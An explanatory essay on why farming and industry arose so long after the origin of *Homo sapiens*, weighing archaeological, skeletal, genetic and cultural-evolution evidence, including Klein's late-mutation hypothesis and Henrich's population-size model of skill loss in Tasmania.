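# Why farming and industry came so long after the modern human mind

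## What the delay is and how long it lasted

Our species, *Homo sapiens*, is about 300,000 years old. For roughly 96 per cent of that time, people lived entirely by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Farming began about 11,500 years ago in the Middle East and later, apparently independently, in China, Central America and West Africa. Machine industry began in Britain about 250 years ago. People had brains as large as ours for nearly all of this history, so brain size alone cannot explain when farming and industry began. Archaeologists, economists and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence have tried to work out what else was needed.

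Most of the dates below come from two surveys by the Cambridge archaeologist Colin Renfrew, *Becoming Human* (2006) and *Inception of agriculture and rearing in the Middle East* (2006). *The shaping of human diversity* gives the date for modern anatomy, and the science writer Sam Kean's *bonus notes* give the dates for the notched bone and for writing.

| Years ago | What appears |
|---|---|
| about 300,000 | Oldest fossils that researchers commonly assign to *Homo sapiens*, in Africa |
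| 240,000–200,000 | Fully modern anatomy, in one African lineage |
| about 70,000 | Pierced shell beads and a piece of ochre with an engraved pattern, at Blombos Cave in South Africa |
| 60,000–50,000 | Main spread of modern humans out of Africa |
| about 42,000 | A notched baboon bone, perhaps a tally, at Border Cave in South Africa |
| over 30,000 | Cave paintings at Chauvet in France |
| about 14,500 | First villages, in the Levant, whose people still lived on wild food |
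| about 11,500 | First farming economy, also in the Levant |
| about 5,500 | First writing, soon after the first cities, in Mesopotamia |
| about 250 | Industrial Revolution, in Britain |

### Three gaps

The timeline contains three long waits, and nothing guarantees that they share a cause.

The wait for symbols runs from the first modern brains to the time when people regularly left art, ornaments and deliberate marks. Archaeologists identify its end by looking for behavioural modernity. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024), a paper on how to explain human evolution, uses the term for a set of behaviours, chiefly cultural ones, that only *Homo sapiens* had, or that were much more developed or widespread in *Homo sapiens* than in Neanderthals and Denisovans. In practice, excavators work from a checklist of figurative art, beads, pigments, burials, bone tools, stone carried over long distances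 and planned hunting. A bead necklace is good evidence that somebody could think in symbols. The absence of beads is weaker evidence that people could not, because they may have worn feathers, which rot, or had no strangers to impress. For a long time, the orthodox view was that all these behaviours appeared suddenly in Europe around 50,000 years ago, but African finds such as those at Blombos have since shown that they appeared over a much longer period.

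The delay before farming runs from that record of symbols to the first fields, and the delay before industry runs from the first fields to the first factories. The length of each depends on the dates used for its start and end.

| Wait | Longer reckoning | Shorter reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| For symbols | 260,000 years (from 300,000 to 40,000 years ago) | 130,000 years (from 200,000 to 70,000 years ago) |
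| For farming | 58,500 years (from 70,000 years ago) | 28,500 years (from 40,000 years ago) |
| For industry | 11,250 years (from the first farming) | 5,250 years (from the first writing) |

Whether the wait for symbols ended 70,000 or 40,000 years ago is a judgement about how much counts as a rich record. A few beads and an engraved lump of ochre from Blombos are enough for the earlier date, but a standard that requires painted caves and carved figures gives the later one. Choosing the later date makes the wait for symbols 30,000 years longer and the wait for farming 30,000 years shorter, so the total wait is the same.

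The length of the delay depends on when our species began. *Deciphering African late middle Pleistocene hominin diversity* tentatively proposes that our origin had two stages. Between 350,000 and 200,000 years ago, separate African populations developed local forms that the paper classes as pre-*Homo sapiens*. Between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, some of these populations expanded and interbred, and anatomically modern people emerged. On that account, the 300,000-year-old fossils would belong to the first stage, and the delay would be at least a third shorter.

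Renfrew uses an even more cautious starting point, arguing that a child born today would differ very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago. The people who left Africa around then settled Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas, and lost touch with one another. Their descendants everywhere have the same capacity for language, which is hard to explain unless the capacity already existed when they left. Counting from 60,000 years ago, the time before farming was 48,500 years, about a sixth of the longest estimate but still more than four times as long as the time between farming and industry.

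The delay can also be measured by how many times the world economy doubled in size. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long each doubling took: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers of the Pleistocene (the epoch of repeated ice ages that ended 11,700 years ago), 909 years among farmers, and 6.3 years in industrial society. At those rates, the economy doubled little more than once between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farms, and about twelve times between the first farms and the first factories. The hunter-gatherer figure must rest on rough estimates of how many people were alive, so the exact number is unreliable. But the estimates imply that the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast, a difference so large that it would still be substantial if the figure were well off.

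### Renfrew's sapient paradox

Renfrew posed the puzzle in 1996 and gave it its usual name, the sapient paradox. His version concerns settled life as much as food. Renfrew writes that our species formed in Africa more than 100,000 years ago, began to leave at least 60,000 years ago, and lived in Europe and many other regions by about 40,000 years ago. He asked why it then took another 30,000 years to settle down and farm. He was impressed by the physical scale of the change. At Çatalhöyük, a farming settlement of the eighth millennium BC in what is now Turkey, people lived between solid mudbrick walls, in rooms whose shape they had chosen and often hung with bulls' heads. The hunter-gatherers before them had lived in caves and flimsy shelters.

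Renfrew divides the human past into two phases. In the speciation phase, genes and culture changed together and produced our species, with its tools, control of fire, speech and ability to guess what other people are thinking. In the tectonic phase, which he named after the Greek word for carpenter, genes changed much less, and people changed how they lived by using the material world in new ways, from mudbrick to coinage.

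He dated the start of the tectonic phase differently in different works. *Becoming Human* places it at the spread out of Africa, 60,000 years ago. *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013) places it only 10,000 years ago, dates the origin of the species to 200,000 years ago, and calls the signs of mind before farming "meagre". The choice of date changes what has to be explained. With the earlier date, the delay falls within the tectonic phase, and the question is why people who already had everything they needed built so little for so long. With the later date, some 190,000 years separate the origin of the species from the start of the building, which raises the possibility that something was still missing.

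Not everyone accepts that there is a paradox. Merlin Donald (2009), in *The sapient paradox*, a review of a volume that Renfrew co-edited, considered two arguments against it. The first is that the Ice Age may have made farming impossible until about 12,000 years ago, and that people took it up promptly once they could. The second is that there may have been no delay, because people in the supposed waiting period built boats, navigated, painted and carved, and a historian who dates the take-off from the first boat or the first painted cave will see gradual progress. Donald thought both points fair, but still held that change accelerated dramatically about 10,000 years ago and that there is no evidence of a major change in the brain to go with it. The boats and paintings do show that people were far from idle during the wait, but anyone who counts them as the start of the take-off must still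 explain why change stayed so slow for tens of thousands of years and then became so fast.

### Quality, speed and collective intelligence

What sort of advantage did these early people have, if it took so long to show? *Superintelligence 5* (2014), which Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of artificial intelligence, wrote for a reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out his three ways for one mind or system to be more intelligent than another. The first is speed, which means doing what a human mind does, but faster. The second is collective intelligence, in which many smaller minds share the work. It improves when more minds join or when they organise themselves better, and it works best on tasks that divide into parts. The third, quality, is harder to define. A mind of higher quality can do mental work that other minds cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they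 can all do. Bostrom illustrates this with the difference between people and other animals. A chimpanzee could not plan an irrigation canal, however much time it had.

By this standard, early humans had quality intelligence, relative to every other animal, from the start. Bostrom traces it to fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation, which let people think abstractly, explain complicated thoughts to each other and build up knowledge over generations. There is no sign that human thought has since become much faster, but collective intelligence has grown enormously, and Bostrom gives that growth a large role in his account. After people adopted farming, there were more of them to have ideas, they lived closer together, which helped ideas spread, and some could specialise.

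He also argues that each of the three forms could eventually be used to produce the other two, so they have the same "indirect reach" however much they differ in what they can do directly. Human history suggests how long this can take. Humans had a clear advantage in quality, but they took at least 48,500 years, and perhaps well over 200,000, to build the dense, literate, specialised societies that their abilities made possible.

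One response is that the advantage was real but barely enough. Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled the niche because they reached it first. A species with barely enough intelligence would be expected to start slowly, roughly as humans did. Yet with the same brains, humans later went from the first factories to spaceflight in about two centuries. Something outside the individual brain probably made their intelligence more effective, unless the brain itself changed late in ways that skulls do not show.

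### Rope, the wheel and writing

In 2017 Grace asked why, if people had been behaviourally modern for about 50,000 years, they had no rope until 28,000 years ago (a delay of about 22,000 years), no wheel until about 4000 BC and no writing until about 3000 BC.

The delay may not have happened. In an online discussion of her question, *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* (2018), readers pointed out that cord rots, so the oldest surviving piece shows only the latest date at which somebody could have invented it. One of them quoted a report of twisted plant fibres from a site in France that Neanderthals occupied 90,000 years ago. The fibres are only 0.7 millimetres long, so they are weak evidence, but the warning about rot applies to anything made from plants, skin or wood. Another reader raised a different difficulty, arguing that wheels became really useful once animals could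 pull a bigger load than they could carry, so people without draught animals had little reason to make them.

Grace collected the many answers she received into a list. The list is a brainstorm and does not weigh the answers against each other, but most of them fall under causes that scholars have studied separately, some before the list and some since. Brains 50,000 years ago may have worked less well, or people may have lacked a few concepts so basic that we can hardly imagine being without them, such as the idea of changing one's surroundings to improve them. People may also have invented things repeatedly and lost the knowledge each time because groups were small and seldom met. A reader in the online discussion added that someone with a valuable trick might have taught it only to family. Another suggestion in the list is that so few people were alive between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago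 that they did less thinking in total than people have done in the past hundred years.

Many of the answers concern whether inventing was worth the trouble. Most inventions are of no use to a hunter-gatherer, a crude fix often does nearly as well, and trying something new can kill you. Neighbours may resent a person who works too cleverly. The benefits of inventing also come late, so inventors need spare wealth to live on, and perhaps institutions to lend it, which applies to eighteenth-century Britain as much as to the Stone Age. Other answers concern prerequisites. Some inventions, such as chariots and roads, need each other. Each layer of technique has to become common before anyone can build on it, and much of what passes for modern intelligence depends on writing and stored data. Inventing is also harder than it looks in hindsight, which hides the dead ends. Posing the problem is half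 the work, and dead ends multiply when nobody knows why a technique works. The list omits climate, the explanation that archaeologists have debated since the early twentieth century.

### Timing as well as outcome

Many of these answers would explain why invention is slow at any time and place, but invention sped up 11,500 years ago. A cause that stayed constant, such as the difficulty of inventing, cannot explain that change by itself. *Expanding the causal menu* approaches such questions from an interventionist view, on which a cause is something that, if changed, would change the result. A large brain counts as a cause of farming because there would have been no farming without it. But if brain size did not change when farming began, something else must have made the difference then.

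Renfrew argues that a warmer climate does not by itself explain why farming began when it did. Farming took hold in the Levant around 9500 BC, just as the warm Holocene epoch began, but several earlier warm spells had produced no farms, and the first villages date from a warm spell before the final cold one. A climate explanation therefore has to identify something in the last warming that the earlier ones lacked. Renfrew suggests that its climate was steadier.

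An explanation also has to account for where farming and industry began. Farming began separately in several regions after the Ice Age and, as far as anyone knows, nowhere before then. Aboriginal Australians, whose ancestors took part in the same spread out of Africa, continued to hunt and gather, though Renfrew notes that their culture grew more complex in other ways. Sustained industrial growth began in one country and spread from there. Farming's several separate origins are hard to explain if it was a lucky accident, while Australia is a problem for any theory that a sufficiently clever population will eventually farm.

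## Whether the human mind itself changed late

Early *Homo sapiens* had brains as large as ours, but a brain's size does not determine how well it works. If theirs worked less well, that would explain part of the delay. The question is about cognitive capacity, meaning what a person's brain can learn and work out, rather than what other people have taught them. Nobody can test the dead, so the evidence has to come from the things they left behind, the shape of their skulls, and the DNA of ancient and living people.

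### Klein's neural change

The Stanford archaeologist Richard Klein has long argued that the mind changed late. *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (Klein 1995) lists ten novelties that he dated to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. They include undisputed art, standard tools of bone and ivory, elaborate graves, fishing, stone carried in bulk over scores or hundreds of kilometres, and the settlement of the coldest parts of Eurasia. Stone tools also began to change faster and to differ more from place to place. Before that, in Klein's view, Africans who looked almost like us left the same kinds of archaeological remains as the Neanderthals.

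Klein thought the simplest explanation was a change in the brain. Brains had grown over more than two million years, and some earlier advances, such as the first stone tools, roughly coincided with increases in their size. By 150,000 years ago they had reached about their present size, so any later improvement must have been in their internal organisation. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), he put the change at about 45,000 years ago and suggested that a single lucky mutation in a small East African population had reorganised the brain and perhaps made modern speech possible.

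Some of his best evidence comes from caves on the South African coast, where people camped from about 120,000 to 60,000 years ago. They made careful stone tools, buried their dead and hunted eland, a large but docile antelope. They rarely killed buffalo, which are dangerous, or worked bone, and they did not fish or build durable shelters. People who camped in the same caves 20,000 years ago did all four.

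Klein also compared two migrations. About 100,000 years ago, Africans with modern bodies spread into the Middle East during a warm spell, then withdrew when the cold returned. About 60,000 years later, people with much the same bodies moved into a colder Europe, and the Neanderthals there died out within a few thousand years.

A single mutation would explain all these differences. Most of Klein's colleagues who accepted a sudden leap preferred a social cause, such as population growth that carried people past some threshold. Klein replied that nobody had explained why people crossed the threshold when they did. He added that most African populations seem to have shrunk during a drought between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago.

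Nobody can observe the mutation. Klein conceded that his proposal "isn't testable" for now, since fossils record neither the brain's internal structure nor the beginning of speech. But he said that numerous modern artefacts from Africa that were indisputably much older than 45,000 years would refute it, as would signs of a sudden population shift that could have changed behaviour.

To show that one small mutation could matter so much, Klein pointed to FOXP2, a newly discovered gene whose damaged form leaves people struggling with language. Geneticists have since found the human version in Neanderthal DNA too, as the archaeologist John Shea points out in American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011), so FOXP2 is no longer a candidate. Some other gene could still have had the effect Klein proposed, but he didn't suggest a specific one.

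### What a braincase can show

Klein doubted that skulls would ever reveal much about how a brain was organised. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, nevertheless found a late physical change. They scanned 20 fossil braincases of *Homo sapiens* and made a digital cast of the inside of each, called an endocast, which shows the brain's approximate size and outer shape. The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, held about 1,400 millilitres, which is within today's range, but they were long and low like a Neanderthal's rather than round like ours. Braincases became rounder over time and reached the modern range of shapes between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

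Those two dates mostly reflect which skulls the team had. According to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the 20 are between 120,000 and 115,000 years old, and the next oldest is about 36,000. Without skulls from the 80,000 years in between, the sample cannot show whether brains became round 90,000 years ago, well before the beads at Blombos, or 40,000 years ago, well after them. The change could have come at Klein's date or 40,000 years earlier.

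The rounder braincase might matter because it bulges over the parietal lobes and the cerebellum. The parietal lobes help with attention, planning, memory and tool use. The cerebellum coordinates movement and also plays some part in language and social understanding. In people today, the round shape develops within a few months around birth, while the brain's connections are forming. Simon Neubauer argues in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* that a late change in shape therefore suggests that early brain development also changed late in human evolution.

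But an endocast records only the outside of a brain. Neubauer calls endocasts "mute about internal brain organization" and grants that the functions of the bulging regions need not have changed when their shape did. In *Frequently asked questions*, a guide to a genetic study of brain shape, Fisher and Neubauer's co-author Philipp Gunz (2018) see no reason to expect any simple link between the overall shape of a brain and behaviour.

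Their study measured roundness in several thousand living adults and found that it varies within a single population. Certain rare fragments of Neanderthal DNA were associated with very slightly less round brains and with altered activity in two genes, one that helps to produce new nerve cells and one that affects the insulation around nerve fibres. Genes that influence the shape of the head may therefore also influence the brain's wiring, but nobody has shown that the wiring found in rounder heads improves thinking.

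The brain may not have caused the change in shape. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, separated the brain's influence from the face's by looking at children. A child's brain almost stops growing at five or six, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If the brains of early *Homo sapiens* were built differently, the difference should already be visible in their young children.

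Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the skulls of an adult and a child of six or seven who lived about 160,000 years ago at Herto in Ethiopia. They compared these, and later fossils from the Israeli caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, with 125 recent skulls. The braincases of the three fossil children did not differ significantly in shape from those of recent children, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 36 times in 100. The adult braincases did differ significantly, by an amount that chance alone would produce only 2 times in 1,000. The team concluded that brains were already modern in structure by 160,000 years ago, and that adult braincases were long because early people had large faces, perhaps from chewing tougher food.

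The comparison included only three children, a very small sample, and they lay at the edge of the modern range. Allowing for face size removed only part of the difference in adults, and those from Herto and Qafzeh still fell outside the modern range. The comparison also left out the Jebel Irhoud fossils, so it cannot show what brains were like 300,000 years ago.

Neubauer had already rejected an explanation of this kind, arguing that faces looked modern long before braincases became round. The measurements from Herto could reconcile the two teams' observations, because over the past 160,000 years faces changed only moderately in shape but shrank a great deal. The skull evidence is therefore compatible with either a late gain in ability or no change in ability since before Herto.

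### Harpoons, stone tools and a hand on a cave wall

Klein's proposal also predicts that artefacts showing modern behaviour should be very rare before about 50,000 years ago. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this in 2000 in a long review of the African evidence, *The Revolution That Wasn't*. Stanford Magazine describes McBrearty's view that the new behaviours appeared one by one over many thousands of years, among people who had our mental abilities at least 130,000 and perhaps 260,000 years ago. In her view, competition between growing populations pushed people to make better tools, hunt more dangerous animals and perhaps use art to mark their territory.

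The two sides disagreed over particular finds. Excavators in the Democratic Republic of the Congo recovered barbed bone harpoons from a 90,000-year-old site. Klein noticed that the harpoons were less worn than the animal bones around them and suspected that they had slipped down from a younger layer. He also doubted that a few isolated masterpieces, such as the engraved ochre from Blombos, could outweigh the large quantity of plainer material, and asked why people who could make such things so early had made so few.

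The rarity of early finds in Africa is weak evidence that the mind changed late, because few would turn up even if people there already had modern minds. Klein himself gave the reasons: archaeologists have searched Europe far more thoroughly than Africa, early populations were small, and Africa lacks the deep caves that preserved the paintings of France.

Shea thinks "modernity" is the wrong thing to look for, because dividing people into modern and non-modern would misclassify many groups with undoubtedly modern minds. For example, a person today who hurriedly strikes flakes off a river pebble can produce tools indistinguishable from those of *Homo habilis*, a human species of about two million years ago. Shea also cites Erella Hovers and Anna Belfer-Cohen, who observed that the supposedly modern behaviours appear at a few sites, or for a few thousand years in one region, and then vanish.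 This is easier to explain as the loss of a skill, which can happen in a generation, than as the loss of a useful gene carried by everyone in a population, which seldom happens.

Shea proposed measuring how much behaviour varied instead of how modern it was. He took sites in eastern Africa between 284,000 and 6,000 years old and recorded which of five basic methods of working stone people used at each. The mix of methods varied widely throughout that period, with no steady accumulation and no revolution. Shea admits that the measure is crude, and people could have had varied stone tools without art. But Klein thought the mutation arose in eastern Africa, so if it made toolmakers more versatile, the basic methods used there should show some sign of it.

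A find from Indonesia is harder for Klein to explain. In January 2026, archaeologists led by Adhi Agus Oktaviana and Maxime Aubert reported a hand stencil in a cave in south-eastern Sulawesi that is at least 67,800 years old. They dated it from tiny mineral deposits that had formed over and under the paintings (Nature Asia, *Archaeology*, 2026). The deposits can be dated because they contain uranium, which decays at a known rate. Paint beneath a deposit must be older than the deposit, so the figure is a minimum.

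A second stencil near it is about 60,900 years old, according to Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia*. The older stencil has narrow, claw-like fingers, a style known only from Sulawesi. Someone seems to have reshaped its outline on purpose.

If *Homo sapiens* made the stencil, they did so without Klein's mutation, because their ancestors had left Africa well before it. The archaeologist Chris Clarkson, who was not on the team, told Live Science for *World's oldest known rock art predates modern humans' entrance into Europe* that *Homo sapiens* was the likeliest maker. He inferred this from the dates, which match the species' arrival in the region. But a different maker would not support Klein's argument much, because it would mean that other kinds of human could make stencils too. Some researchers already credit Neanderthals with Spanish stencils that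 are only about 1,100 years younger, according to Arab News' *Archeologists discover world's oldest artwork in Indonesia's Sulawesi*.

Klein asked for numerous African artefacts, and two stencils in Indonesia do not meet that request. He could answer that a stencil takes less imagination than a painted animal, but *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* describes a scene of human-like figures around a pig on the same island, which is also older than the 45,000 years he gave in 2002. The easiest way to keep the mutation hypothesis is to date the mutation before the main spread out of Africa, but then it no longer explains what happened 45,000 years ago.

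### Populations that separated early

Renfrew dated the capacity for language to before the spread out of Africa, because the descendants of the people who left all share it. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, applied the same reasoning to an older separation within Africa, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else. They dated this separation to about 135,000 years ago, using the median estimates from 15 genetic studies. If the capacity for language had evolved after the separation, some populations should lack it or communicate in a fundamentally different way, but all have full languages built in very similar ways.

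The date is uncertain, with estimates in the 15 studies ranging from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. The median estimate is 110,000 years ago in studies of DNA inherited only from mothers and 138,000 in studies of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son.

The reasoning also assumes that the ability did not spread between populations after they separated. Yet a little interbreeding is enough to introduce a useful gene to a new population. If the gene gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage in each generation, its frequency can rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about 900 generations, or roughly 25,000 years. Interbreeding was possible, since even Neanderthals, who had been separate for far longer, interbred with our species. Fisher and Gunz estimate that Neanderthals contributed 1 to 2 per cent of the DNA of people outside Africa.

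Living populations can share a trait that evolved after they separated, and the round braincase may be an example. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* notes that living populations largely share it, which would date it to before 135,000 years ago if shared traits always predated the separation. But the skulls from 120,000 to 115,000 years ago in Neubauer's sample are not yet fully round. Unless those people belonged to side branches that left few descendants, roundness must have spread between populations after they separated, or developed independently in several of them, perhaps as diets became softer.

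An ability that depended on many genes would have been harder to pass on in this way than one that depended on a single mutation. The argument from the Khoisan separation is therefore stronger against the idea that language developed gradually and late than against Klein's proposal, which needed only one gene.

Australia is a better test of the idea that a single mutation was responsible. Its first settlers arrived by sea either 65,000 or 50,000 years ago, depending on which evidence researchers trust, and their descendants have the same capacity for language as everyone else. If the mutation arose in East Africa 45,000 years ago, people would have had to carry it across Asia and the sea, and it would then have had to spread through the whole continent. That is possible, but it is much more likely that the settlers already had the capacity when they arrived.

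Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that language triggered the regular use of ornaments, pigments and engravings about 100,000 years ago. They date the capacity for language to 135,000 years ago at the latest, at least 35,000 years earlier. That seems a plausible time for language to have its effects, but the true interval could be much longer. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern language and that it is at least half a million years old. If they are right, people had language throughout the delay, so its arrival cannot explain any of it.

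### Selection after farming began

*Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility, against Klein, that changes in the genome were a consequence of cultural innovation rather than a cause. Ancient DNA now provides direct evidence for the most recent period.

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. A genetic variant can become more common because it helps its carriers or because people who carry it move in. To tell these apart, the team tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict their variants, after accounting for how the people were related. At 479 places in the genome, they estimated a probability above 99 per cent that there had been sustained selection in one direction. Many of the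 clearest cases involve disease, diet or skin colour.

They also looked for trends in polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by its link to a trait in people today. The score that now predicts results on intelligence tests rose by about 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ) over 10,000 years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. These figures are not estimates of how much ability itself rose, because the scores capture only part of what makes people differ in ability.

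Migration could produce a false trend, so the team repeated the test for schooling with weights from East Asian studies. Any errors due to ancestry in those weights should not correlate with the mixing of ancient European populations, and the trend remained. A check using family studies, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the home, also supported the trend, but more weakly.

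The traits that selection favoured are much less clear. Nobody took a test or went to school during most of the period, and Akbari and colleagues warn that effects measured in industrial societies may not correspond to the traits that helped people in the past. The variants that raise the scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have acted partly on how people stored fat. The team found no trend in the score for brain volume.

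The 479 selected places show no sign of selection on the mind either. Variants there have more than five times their expected influence on blood, immune and inflammatory traits, but for mental, psychiatric and nervous traits the ratio is 0.99, almost exactly what chance would produce. Akbari and colleagues think selection on any one variant affecting the brain is too weak to detect, because there are so many and each has such a small effect. Consistent with this, the trends in the scores for intelligence, income and schooling disappeared only after they removed between 449 and 1,056 places. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the case for cognitive change depends on sums of very small effects.

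Even if the trend reflects better thinking, it came too late to explain the start of farming. People in the Levant were farming 11,500 years ago, but the trends in the scores cover only the past 10,000 years. Farming could more plausibly have caused the selection, by changing what people ate, how closely they lived together and which diseases they caught from their animals. Selection on immune traits strengthened in the Bronze Age, long after farming began.

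The samples go back 18,000 years, but according to the study, adding more people from before 8,000 years ago would increase statistical power the most, so the study could have missed an earlier trend. Such a trend would still describe only one region, and farming began separately in others.

### How much of the delay a late change could cover

The table takes the latest date for each proposed change and assumes, generously, that nobody could have farmed before it.

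| Proposed change | Latest date (years ago) | Delay it could cover, counting from 300,000 years ago | Time still left before farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern brain structure, on Zollikofer's evidence | 160,000 | 140,000 years | 148,500 years |
| Capacity for language, on Miyagawa's evidence | 135,000 | 165,000 years | 123,500 years |
| Klein's mutation, on his 2002 date | 45,000 | 255,000 years | 33,500 years |
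| Round braincase, on Neubauer's evidence | 35,000 | 265,000 years | 23,500 years |

A late change in the mind could explain much of the wait for symbols. If the wait ended 40,000 years ago, Klein's mutation could explain all but its last 5,000 years. If it ended 70,000 years ago, the mutation came 25,000 years too late to explain it, but the lack of a capacity for language could still explain up to 165,000 of the 230,000 years.

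The wait for farming is much harder to explain this way. Even the latest date in the table is 23,500 years before farming began, about twice as long as people have farmed, and people were already engraving systems of signs by 40,000 years ago. A lack of these changes can't explain why people didn't farm during those 23,500 years.

The rise in the polygenic scores is the only change considered here that might explain the delay between farming and industry, but it had mostly levelled off by 2,000 years ago, about 1,750 years before the first factories. The economic historian Gregory Clark has proposed a later round of selection, in which prosperous English families had more surviving children than poor ones, but his thesis depends on evidence from England.

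## How skills build up or get lost between generations

A person can have a modern brain and still lack modern skills, because people learn most of what they can do from others. Few of us could work out alone how to build a kayak fit for the Arctic. Inuit builders can because they learn from the improvements earlier builders made. Such knowledge, improved over generations until no individual could invent it alone, is called cumulative culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2013) write in *The cultural evolution of technology*, "People don't invent complex tools, populations do." If so, people with minds like ours could have kept simple tools for tens of thousands of years because their knowledge built up slowly or was repeatedly lost.

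Suppose twenty people learn to make fishing nets by watching the best net-maker in the camp. They can't see everything that matters, so most of them make slightly worse nets. One learner ties a knot wrongly and happens to get a stronger mesh. She is now the best net-maker, so the next twenty learners copy her, including her mistake. Most of them make worse nets than she does, but their nets may still be better on average than those of the generation before. After many rounds of this, people have nets that nobody designed, and the process works even if nobody knows why the knot holds.

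### Counting the steps in stone tools

Stone tools suggest that cumulative culture is much older than our species. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared ways of making tools across those 3.3 million years. The Debrief's *600000 years ago a transfer of ancient knowledge kicked off a sudden* reports that the comparison covered 57 sites. The two archaeologists worked from published descriptions. They explain in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* that they recorded which of 33 possible techniques each group of toolmakers had used.

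They also needed to know how complex tools can get without cumulative culture, so they scored tools made by other primates, tools made by people who had never worked stone, and the results of striking stones at random. These took between one and six steps. The ranges below for ancient tools come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and, for the oldest period, from Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

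| Age of the tools | Steps needed to make them |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years | 4–7 |
| Less than 600,000 years | 5–18 |

Only the tools in the last row are clearly beyond what novices and apes can manage. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps, so *Homo sapiens* was not the only species with cumulative culture.

The date of 600,000 years ago is less firm than the step counts. In his earlier thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), Paige put the beginning at about two million years ago, when toolmakers first worked stone in ways that random striking was unlikely to produce. He also warned that uncertain dates and the large number of recent sites could distort when any acceleration appears to have happened. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people may have improved ropes, nets and wooden structures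 even earlier, which would have left no trace. An earlier start would strengthen the main conclusion that people had cumulative culture throughout the delay, since it began at least 300,000 years before the oldest fossils of our species. The puzzle is why it produced so little for so long.

### When copying improves a skill and when it ruins it

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that whether skills build up or get lost depends on how many people learn from one another. In his model, N learners all try to copy the best performer. The copying loss, α, is how far a typical learner falls short of that performer, and it is large for skills that are hard to learn by watching. The spread, β, measures how much learners' results differ because they guess differently about what they have seen.

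Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, and a few do much better. In a population with this distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. If everyone copied the best person perfectly, average skill would rise by exactly that amount in one generation. Because copying is imperfect, the typical learner loses α. The few very good results then pull the average up again by βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Adding the three effects gives:

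**Change in average skill per generation = −α + β(ε + ln N)**

If the result is positive, the skill improves, and if it is negative, the skill decays. Setting the change to zero and solving for N gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

**N\* = e^(α/β − ε)**

The threshold is e^4.423, or about 83 learners, for a skill with α/β = 5, and e^7.423, or about 1,670, for a harder skill with α/β = 8. It rises steeply because fewer learners beat the best performer as α/β increases. The distribution implies that about 1 learner in 150 does so when α/β is 5, but only about 1 in 3,000 when it is 8. A population at either threshold produces roughly one such learner every two generations, which is just enough to make up for everyone else's losses.

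The table shows what the equation predicts for both skills, in units of β per generation.

| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 5) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 |

If the number of learners, N, falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one, even though their intelligence has not changed. N includes everyone who learns from the same pool of performers, so neighbouring bands that meet often count together, while a large population of isolated bands behaves like many small populations.

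The model predicts that even tiny populations will keep an easy skill, and the long survival of the simplest stone tools fits this. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looked for breaks in the dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple flaked stones. It found no gap long enough to suggest that people had ever lost the ability to make them. But novices can make tools this simple unaided, so people could instead have lost the skill and soon reinvented it.

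### Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

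Some of the difference seems to be due to lost skills. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, excavators found one bone tool for every three stone tools in deposits 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in deposits 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones, common in older rubbish heaps, were gone by 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later described Tasmanians refusing fish in disgust. Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer. Henrich thought his model predicted this mixture of loss and improvement, provided that the lost skills were the harder ones.

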